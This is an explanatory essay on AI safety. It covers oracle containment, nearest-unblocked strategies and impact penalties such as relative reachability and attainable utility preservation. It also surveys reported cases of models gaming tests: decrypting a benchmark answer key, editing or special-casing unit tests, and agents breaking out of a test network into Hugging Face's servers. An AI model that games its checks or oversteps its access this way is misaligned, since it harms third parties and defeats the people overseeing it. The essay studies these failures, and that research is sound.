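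The designers could try to supply the missing part by forbidding certain kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about people. *brainstorm of things that could force an ai team to burn*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on possible obstacles for AI developers, warns that simple bans on a domain of reasoning also lead to nearest unblocked strategies, and that a proper solution requires redesigning the system. An oracle that may not reason about the engineer could still reason about "the process that moves the gates", which is another description of the engineer.

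Moving electrons inside a circuit can also have effects outside it. One of Arbital's ways of winning a real-world chess game is to make badly designed circuits act as a radio and reach a nearby wireless network. A system that did this would have moved electrons only in its own circuits. The designers could ban radio signals, but then they would have to consider heat, noise and power consumption, and they would be back to banning one method only to face another.

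Consulting a source usually means sending something to it. Fetching a web page involves sending a request, which can carry a message or trigger an action, such as confirming an order. If the source is a person on the telephone, the oracle can say things to them. Copying the sources onto a disk beforehand would remove most of this risk, but the information could then be out of date. For example, a town's forecast would be based on yesterday's river levels.

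The ten-page limit restricts only the length of the answer. Ten pages hold perhaps 30,000 characters, enough for a persuasive letter or a complete computer program. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing the output of AI systems, says that when an institution limits the length of submissions, people compress their text. The effort this took discouraged it before generative AI, but language models now do it routinely.

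Bostrom's clauses should protect better together than separately, because an oracle with only five seconds has less opportunity to perfect its ten pages. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for combining limits on the same grounds, since evading one shifts the burden onto another. But it predicts that the protection will weaken as systems get better at optimising, until only judging the content can distinguish good submissions from bad ones. The river oracle could already satisfy all four clauses with a single method. It could calculate for five seconds on its own circuits, consult only the permitted sources, and print one page that forecasts a flood and advises the engineer to open the gates immediately to relieve pressure on the dam. If the engineer followed the advice, the river would rise and make the forecast correct.

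### What do "the box" and "the system" refer to?

Bostrom could have pointed at a machine to show what he meant by "these circuits", but programmers writing a formula have to define such terms. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses how this difficulty arises with the box itself, with copies of the system, and when the system's theory of physics changes.

A rule that the oracle must affect nothing outside its box has to define where the box ends. If the box is the computer's metal case, the power cable and the printer are outside it. If the box is the room, the pipes that cool the room are outside it, but a technician who comes in to change a disk is inside. If the designers define the box by coordinates in space, they have to measure them relative to some object, because the Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and the oracle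 may be able to move that object.

A rule about what "the system" may do becomes unclear when the system can copy itself. Suppose the rule is that the system must stay in the box, and it sends a copy of its program to a computer in another city. If the copy doesn't count as "the system", the oracle hasn't broken the rule. If it does, the designers have to decide how similar a program must be to count. A copy with one line changed presumably counts, while a newly written program with the same goal presumably doesn't, even though it could do just as much harm.

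A new physical theory can make a definition fail even if nobody changes its wording. A chemist in 1770, for example, might have forbidden a machine to release phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning objects gave off. If the machine learned about oxygen and concluded that phlogiston does not exist, the rule, taken literally, would forbid nothing, and the machine could burn down the laboratory without breaking it. A rule about electrons could fail in the same way if a superintelligence found a better theory of matter. Yudkowsky made a related argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*. People once did not know that they were made of cells, and a superintelligence might likewise divide the world into parts that nobody has yet discovered. Its categories would not necessarily match the ones in its instructions.

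People often manage with vague rules. An employee who has to stay in the office until five doesn't ask whether the balcony counts, and if he did, his manager could decide. Vagueness becomes dangerous when a system benefits from an unusual reading and can search for one. A language model can learn roughly what people mean by "the box" from ordinary text, so its developers may not need to define it themselves. But the model can still choose its methods by a score that doesn't depend on whether they fit that meaning.

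### Does the problem affect only explicit maximisers?

In a comment on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI with human feedback, agreed with most of the argument but took it as a reason to reject designs in which an AI pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system that maximises one thing and relies on an improvised penalty to rule out bad solutions, because such a plan "looks totally doomed". He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined quantity.

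Yudkowsky answered that his disagreement with Christiano might be about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Christiano's alternative was an "approval agent", roughly a system that does what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected such an agent to turn out to maximise something too, once somebody specified in detail how it worked.

Christiano's reply is right about the strictest version of the problem. The certainty in the bottom row of the table applies only to a system that picks the best of all its options. But the rows above it show that weaker selection can be dangerous too, and Arbital's first precondition requires only some kind of search. That search can also happen during training, when developers select among a model's behaviours by keeping whatever scores well. Existing AI systems have already got around rules in this way.

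The LessWrong post *where does adversarial pressure come from* argues that if a designer's assumption is false, such as that no command from the oracle can reach the dam, a system that is good enough at learning what is true will cause harm whether or not it is an agent. This seems too strong, because a forecaster could learn that the dam accepts its commands and never send one. Something has to make the system act on what it knows, and in an answer-maximising system that is the pursuit of a higher score.

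### Could a system learn the pattern behind its bans?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, has suggested that an AI could generalize from the bans it is given instead of obeying each one literally. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after they forbid that. The robot could instead look for what the bans have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied examples could work out restrictions very unlike any it had received, but he leaves open whether this is possible, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

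The suggestion would help with the vases, and probably with sunken barges. But several patterns fit any set of bans, just as several categories fitted the teacher's four numbers. Suppose the river oracle's designers have forbidden it to open the dam, block the channel or overwrite the gauge reading. These bans fit the pattern "do not interfere with the river or its measurement". They also fit "do not do anything the designers will notice", because the designers banned only methods they had noticed or imagined. More bans of the same kind wouldn't help the oracle tell these patterns apart.

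A learned pattern can also have gaps. If it covers 99.9% of harmful methods, it misses ten out of 10,000, and a maximiser will pick one of those. To do better than a written list, the system has to learn the pattern without error or avoid doubtful cases. Avoiding doubtful cases is a form of the narrow permissions described above, and also excludes useful methods. Designers could also combine permissions with a separate program that checks each step.

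Whether a system could learn the pattern without error depends partly on how simple the pattern is. Arbital argues that human values as a whole are too complicated for any simple concept to capture. But it also describes how early AI researchers who used formal logic needed one special case after another to represent a burglar alarm that an earthquake could also set off. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled such cases compactly and ended the need for patches. Arbital adds that a patch-resistant problem is not necessarily unsolvable. An oracle's allowable methods could also turn out to have a simple description, since they need not cover everything that people value, but Bostrom's four clauses did not provide one.

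## Have existing AI systems reached answers by methods nobody intended?

Nobody has built an answer-maximising oracle that could open a dam, so there is no record of how one behaves. But developers train many AI systems by rewarding whatever scores well, and some of these systems have satisfied the literal wording of a task in ways their developers didn't want. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the unintended method earns a high score. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests of language models on programming and security tasks, where testers can review everything the model did.

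### Finding the answer instead of working it out

OpenAI (2024) described an early case in the system card (a published safety report) for its o1 models. A version of o1-preview without its final safety training was attempting "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to read a secret text. The model made 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges. In one attempt, the vulnerable program failed to start because of a bug. The model searched the network for the program and found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake. It briefly tried to repair the program, then started a new copy with a command to print the secret text.

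OpenAI called this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. Both descriptions seem fair. This was one attempt out of more than a thousand, and OpenAI did not observe the behaviour when it tested the finished o1 a few months later. The model got its answer by starting a process outside its own workspace, though that process only printed a file, so it was not an optimiser.

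A case from early 2026 is closer to an oracle's work, because the task was to answer questions. Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model suspected that a question belonged to a test, worked through a list of known tests to identify it, and sent out subagents to search for it. The model found an encrypted answer key online, found the password in public code, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers.

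*Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's account, describes two deliberate cases like this, one of which used 40.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On nine other questions, the model came across leaked answers while searching. These 11 questions were 0.87% of the total for a set-up with several agents working together. A single agent reached an answer in an unintended way on 0.24% of questions, probably because it searched less and so found fewer leaks.

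Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, so the shortcut had added only three correct answers. A strict answer-maximising system that knew about the key would have looked for it on almost every question, since the key is more reliable than a search that succeeds about 87% of the time. Opus 4.6 looked for it on only two. The method also used a lot of computing, so a penalty on computing would have discouraged it, but would not have discouraged the river oracle's command to open the dam, which uses little.

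The most serious case harmed another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a working attack on vulnerable software. The test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported later that month that the models had got online through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program. They had inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and had broken into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A few days before the break-in, heavy use by the agents had also put OpenAI's own supporting program out of action.

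This case illustrates much of the theoretical argument. The agents were looking for correct solutions, they extended their search from the software they were given to the place where the solutions might be stored, and the side effects affected people who had no part in the test. But OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and the tasks involved attacking software, so breaking into computers was part of the job and only the target was unintended.

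An incident from May is less open to this objection, because nothing about the task suggested attacking a network. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it couldn't open because it was offline. It reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to get around the network restriction.

The ExploitGym figures also fit the expectation that external methods are most attractive on questions a system can't answer by itself. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussion.

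### What happens when the instructions mention the method

Developers might have prevented all these cases by telling the model not to use these methods, and several groups have tested how much such instructions help.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a collection of AI research tasks. This may be because the model could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks. On one of those tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. Another task was to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that looked up the correct result, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it.

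METR then tried adding various instructions to the prompt for a single task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to reliably detect a modest effect, such as a drop in the cheating rate from 80% to 65%, but METR would almost certainly have noticed a fall to near zero.

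The LessWrong post *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found o3 cheating, often when its instructions forbade it. The post compared five models in four scenarios, one of them adapted from a chess experiment by Palisade Research, and o3 cheated by far the most.

A different choice of words had a much larger effect in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). The researchers altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that doubles a number, while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5. A program can pass such a test only by departing from the description, so every pass is a case of cheating. The study used 103 short problems and 349 tasks from larger software projects, each in two versions.

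Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on one version of the short problems, and every prompt included the ban "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt, which also told the model to pass all the tests, and under the next loosest, which did not. The strictest prompt told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape its code to get past the tests. Under this prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

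Anthropic has made similar comparisons. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible tasks with and without a prompt against cheating. The tasks involved writing code or operating a computer through its screen. In the table, the "looser" column includes prompts that do not mention cheating.

| Model | Kind of impossible task | Looser prompt | Stricter prompt |
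|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Larger projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Larger projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding (Anthropic) | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding (Anthropic) | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer (Anthropic) | 24.0% | 31.6% |
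| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer (Anthropic) | 13.3% | 3.8% |

GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it not to cheat, but that result is the exception. The same kind of prompt lowered its rate by only 12 percentage points on larger projects, and Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt than without it when operating a computer. That rise could be chance, but the prompt clearly didn't solve the problem.

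The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that models ignore bans on particular acts but respect a plain statement of what people want. "Solve the task in the intended way" is a plain statement of intent, and it had almost no effect in METR's test. The strictest prompt of Zhong and colleagues stated an intention, but it also gave the model something acceptable to do when it could not pass the tests honestly, and it included a wider ban on shaping the code to the tests.

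Another of their experiments suggests that giving models an acceptable alternative can greatly reduce cheating. When models working on the larger projects could hand a faulty task over to a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The equivalent for the river oracle would be permission to reply "I can't forecast this well enough". A scoring rule that gives this reply the same score as a wrong answer effectively withdraws that permission.

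Prompts can also prescribe a method instead of forbidding one. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which is described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* relates two of the findings. An OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task but did the task without it, and an Anthropic agent took a shortcut although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. The first case is a small failure of the approach Arbital recommends, which is to list what is allowed. A list of approved methods protects nobody if the system can use other methods, so something other than the prompt has to enforce the list.

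After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for OpenAI customers' agents. The instructions and software changed together, so the experiments don't show how much the instructions alone reduced the rate.

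### Closing one route to an answer

According to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, a system will respond to a ban with a close variant of the banned act. Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating, three of which technically complied with the ban on modifying tests. Some programs recognised the test and returned what it expected. Others changed how two values are compared, so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one. Others counted how many times the test had called them and varied their answers accordingly.

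For both GPT-5 and o3, each of the four kinds of cheating made up more than 14% of the model's cheating on one version of the larger projects. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the prompt banned. Better wording of the ban would not have fixed this disobedience. Every prompt contained the ban, so nobody knows whether GPT-5 would have edited tests more often without it.

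The researchers also enforced the ban by undoing any edits to the tests before scoring. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing, though it did not eliminate the other kinds of cheating. The maximiser in the theoretical argument would instead have switched to one of the other three methods and cheated about as often as before. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

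OpenAI's agents did find a replacement. Their message board ran on the supporting program, which supplied them with software packages. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the agents' shared password, blocked the parts of the program that it knew to be vulnerable, and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving messages in the names of folders instead of in files, which is nearly the same as the method OpenAI had blocked. Some had also found a separate flaw that let them reach the internet. The research model had an advantage because part of its training took place while the earlier message board was in use.

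The two cases may differ because of how much searching the models could do. Agents in ImpossibleBench had at most 50 turns on the larger projects. OpenAI let some of its agents reason far more than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. A ban that holds against a short search can fail against a long one, as in the calculation with a million methods.

Training a model not to cheat may also replace one exploit with another. METR reports an OpenAI finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in cleverer ways that are harder to detect. METR suggests repairing the scoring program whenever someone finds a flaw in it, instead of punishing the model. This removes the reward for the exploit without rewarding a better-hidden one, but it fixes only one flaw at a time.

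### Unclear instructions, habit or pursuit of the score

Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench contained two incompatible instructions, to follow the description and to pass every test, so a model that only passed the tests had still obeyed one of them. On some of METR's tasks, o3 consistently said afterwards that its actions matched what the user wanted.

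But this can't be the whole explanation. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the scoring program's result matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR adds that people who attempted its tasks could earn money for high scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated as the models did.

Models may also carry habits over from their training. METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, so a model that cheats in them probably learned to do so earlier, in training that resembled the tests. In many runs of one task, the agent tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, which suggests a habit more than a careful search for the best available method.

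OpenAI's review of the training behind the Hugging Face incident shows how such habits can form. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page gave it no way to set the time. It took administrator rights on its machine, changed the time directly, and was also rewarded. Cheating became more common over these training runs, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files.

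The remaining explanation is that models have learned to work out what will be scored and to aim for it, which is the explanation closest to an answer-maximising system. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of an OpenAI model from late in training that had to produce a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

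To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some harmless feature f of a program, such as one way of writing a loop, while the company's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the leadership prefers f).

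As a hypothetical example, if the first copy used the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the leadership.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In later versions, the model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

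This is good evidence that training on scores can lead models to pursue the score itself to some extent, at least if they haven't had safety training. It is weaker evidence about why models cheated in METR's tests because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

The distinction between habit and pursuit of the score matters for an oracle. Designers can reduce bad habits by repairing faulty graders, and a habit is most likely to appear in situations that resemble the training. A system that pursues the score can adapt to situations where no habit would help it, including a river with a dam. Existing models seem to combine the two. GPT-5's fall to 1% is hard to explain if the model was only trying to pass the tests, because the strict prompt didn't change them. The model either gave weight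 to the instruction itself or took it as a sign of what would be scored.

### Lower rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models cheat much less in tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the failures was a side effect. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

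Greater ability does not inevitably lead to cheating. Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that developers' choices greatly affect how much a model cheats.

However, a low rate in a test might not carry over to ordinary work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study on LessWrong, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in situations with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one situation where Fable 5.2 did often cheat, adding a line to the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. That line did not mention the method, yet it had a larger effect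 than most of the stricter prompts in the table above. It had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

Anthropic has looked inside a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for signs that it treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, such signs were connected to a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

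## Can a rule against side effects close the gap?

Designers who can't list every harmful method could instead forbid the oracle from changing the world outside the computer, which most harmful methods do. This would rule out dams, barges and borrowed computers for the river oracle without anyone having to think of them beforehand. The simplest version of the rule lets the oracle affect the world only through its answer.

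In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky describes people proposing this rule to him, with an infinitely bad score as the penalty for breaking it. He replies that no physical computer can obey it. Electrons move through the transistors while the machine thinks, and the hard drive spins, which shifts nearby objects very slightly through gravity. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny disturbance can grow into a large one. (A reader added that programmers used to make the much bigger drives of earlier decades creep across the floor, and even raced them.)

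Every policy therefore incurs the penalty. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the rule makes the expected score infinitely bad, so a small risk is as bad as a certainty. The river oracle would compare 0.800 − ∞ for running its own flood model with 0.999 − ∞ for opening the dam. These scores are equal, so even the strictest possible rule gives the oracle no reason to leave the dam closed.

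### Penalising large effects

A finite penalty that grows with the size of the effect avoids this problem. The oracle would choose the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) − λ · D(π),

where V(π) is the expected score, D(π) is an impact measure (a formula for how much the policy changes the world), and the weight λ is the number of points each unit of change costs. The faint pull of a hard drive then costs almost nothing.

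Suppose opening the dam changes the measured quantity by 0.5, and calculating barely changes it. Opening the dam has an expected score 0.999 − 0.800 = 0.199 higher than calculating, so the penalty outweighs this advantage once 0.5λ exceeds 0.199, or λ exceeds about 0.4. The table adds two other methods, with invented figures for how much each changes the measured quantity.

| Policy | Measured change | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
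|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Borrowed computers | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.730 | −0.070 |
| Opening the dam | 0.5 | 0.849 | 0.749 | −0.001 | −4.001 |
| Overwriting the gauge record | 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.799 |

This rule improves on a list of bans. Sinking a barge that floods the town as badly as the dam would incur a similar penalty, even if nobody had thought of barges. But the oracle now favours methods that raise its score a lot with little measured change. Overwriting the record, which would leave the town with no real forecast, remains the best policy until λ reaches about 10.

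### Armstrong's reduced-impact AI

The formula is easy to write down, but D is hard to define. Armstrong made an early attempt in a 2012 LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. He starts by observing that the most important fact about a world containing an unrestricted superintelligence is what that AI wants. If an AI has a reduced impact, its goals shouldn't matter much, and the world should look much as it would have without the AI.

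To define "without it", he imagines a master AI that can only write the program of a second AI, the disciple. The program travels down a wire, and a random event X almost always lets it through (X = 1) but occasionally erases it (X = 0). The master predicts the future in both cases, and its penalty depends on how far the two predictions differ. Its reward is also capped, in his example at a thousand paperclips, so it has little to gain from a drastic plan.

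Comparing the two predictions world by world would fail, because every world in one set contains a working disciple and every world in the other lacks one. Armstrong therefore groups similar worlds together, using a huge number of measurements such as each country's GDP, the sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. For each group W, the master estimates the probability of W with and without the disciple, and the penalty adds up the differences:

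Σ |P(W | X = 1) − P(W | X = 0)|.

If a group has a probability of 0.31 with the disciple and 0.30 without it, it adds 0.01 to the penalty.

Armstrong concedes that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping all these measurements steady, but he expects this to become less worthwhile as the measurements multiply. He also suggests comparing how much different facts matter to the future. Normally the name of the next American president matters more than an obscure way of hacking human minds with light and sound. If an AI were about to seize power, that order would presumably reverse, and the master could be penalised for the reversal. He leaves open whether anyone could make these ideas rigorous. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) later developed the approach.

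### Hurricanes and a single register

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty over the state of the world gives an AI a reason to exert a huge amount of power. He imagined the AI releasing nanotechnology everywhere to cancel the effects of its own existence. In his example, an oracle correctly answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and the answer makes its reader sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel this effect, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

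Christiano gave two replies. The first was that the AI can always do nothing, so if its reward lies between 0 and 1, it will never choose a plan whose expected penalty exceeds 1. The designers therefore need only a measure that reliably gives worldwide nanotechnology a penalty above 1.

His second reply was that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and a sneeze hardly changes anyone's estimate of the chance of a hurricane. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of 101 small disturbances occur. The oracle controls one of them and can predict each of the other 100 with 90% confidence. Its choice changes its estimate of the chance of a hurricane by 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000002. That choice may decide whether a hurricane forms, but the oracle can't tell which option would cause one.

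This seems to answer the objection from chaos, but not the objection from effects that the oracle can foresee. Another commenter described an oracle whose answer completes a proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. In Yudkowsky's variant, the answer predictably makes a researcher leave a partner, and the oracle then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. Christiano's limit on the penalty rules out the most extreme repairs, but less extreme ones could still be worthwhile for the oracle.

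Christiano also sketched a version in which the answer has no penalized effects for the oracle to repair. The oracle works in a well-insulated box, and the penalty covers only changes outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, someone destroys everything in the box except one register, a small piece of memory that holds the answer. Nobody reads the register until the hour is over. Breaking out to get a better score would cause large changes within the hour, but the effects of the answer all come later, so the penalty doesn't cover them.

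Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure contributed to the safety at all. To him, the safety seemed to come from an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output and then loses the rest of its computer. Christiano agreed that this was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. He had wanted to show that butterfly effects don't defeat the idea, and he doubted that anyone could define a reduced impact that still lets an AI do useful tasks. The scheme also suits only questions whose answers can be scored within the hour, such as a mathematical proof. A forecast of tomorrow's river level can't be scored that soon, so a program that waited until morning to operate the dam would avoid the penalty and still make the forecast correct.

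### Compared with what?

Any measure of change needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare the present one with. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed how much the choice of baseline matters by testing simple agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares.

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the agent started. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, but eating the sushi would be a permanent change from the baseline, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. A river oracle with this baseline would have a reason to stop the river from rising or falling naturally.

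The second baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but gives the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In a different gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, if a flood warning led a town to save its bridge, the oracle could reduce its penalty by destroying the bridge after the scoring.

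The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares the present with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Saving the vase then counts as a side effect only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, little changes at that moment, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the breakage isn't counted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, with the agent idle, and compare what happens. An oracle would need the same correction, since water released from a dam can take hours to reach the town.

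Even this baseline depends on what doing nothing means. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the rule doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

The designers must also choose how to measure the difference from the baseline. One possibility is to ask whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*:

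d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, smaller if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if x is out of reach. The formula gives the average loss of reachability, so each extra broken vase adds to the penalty. An agent can still break eggs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

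With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. It also stopped the agent from pushing a box into a corner, which the simpler measure didn't do with any baseline. Calculating it exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of reachable states with a set of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this version:

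R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The designers also choose N auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as best it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The vertical bars make every difference positive, the sum runs over all N goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

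For example, the river oracle might have two auxiliary goals, keeping the reservoir full and sending boats downstream. If opening the dam lowers what the oracle could achieve on the first goal from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises what it could achieve on the second from 0.4 to 0.6, the differences are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to the 0.5 in the table above.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to achieve many goals that involve the factory, probably including whatever its owners had in mind. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

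The formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. This matters for an oracle because borrowing computers would make almost any goal easier to achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli considered a related case, in which an agent disables its off-switch and so becomes *more* able to pursue its goals. However, the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might evade the penalty by giving the extra ability to a subagent.

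### What the experiments found

The 2019 tests used five gridworlds, each with one thing for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An agent with the full penalty passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed three, and an agent using relative reachability with the never-acted baseline failed two. The successful agent could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect.

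Turner and his co-authors then moved to SafeLife, which *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced as a test of side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent walks around creating or removing cells of certain colours. Its reward doesn't depend on green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed them. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

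| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Creating cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

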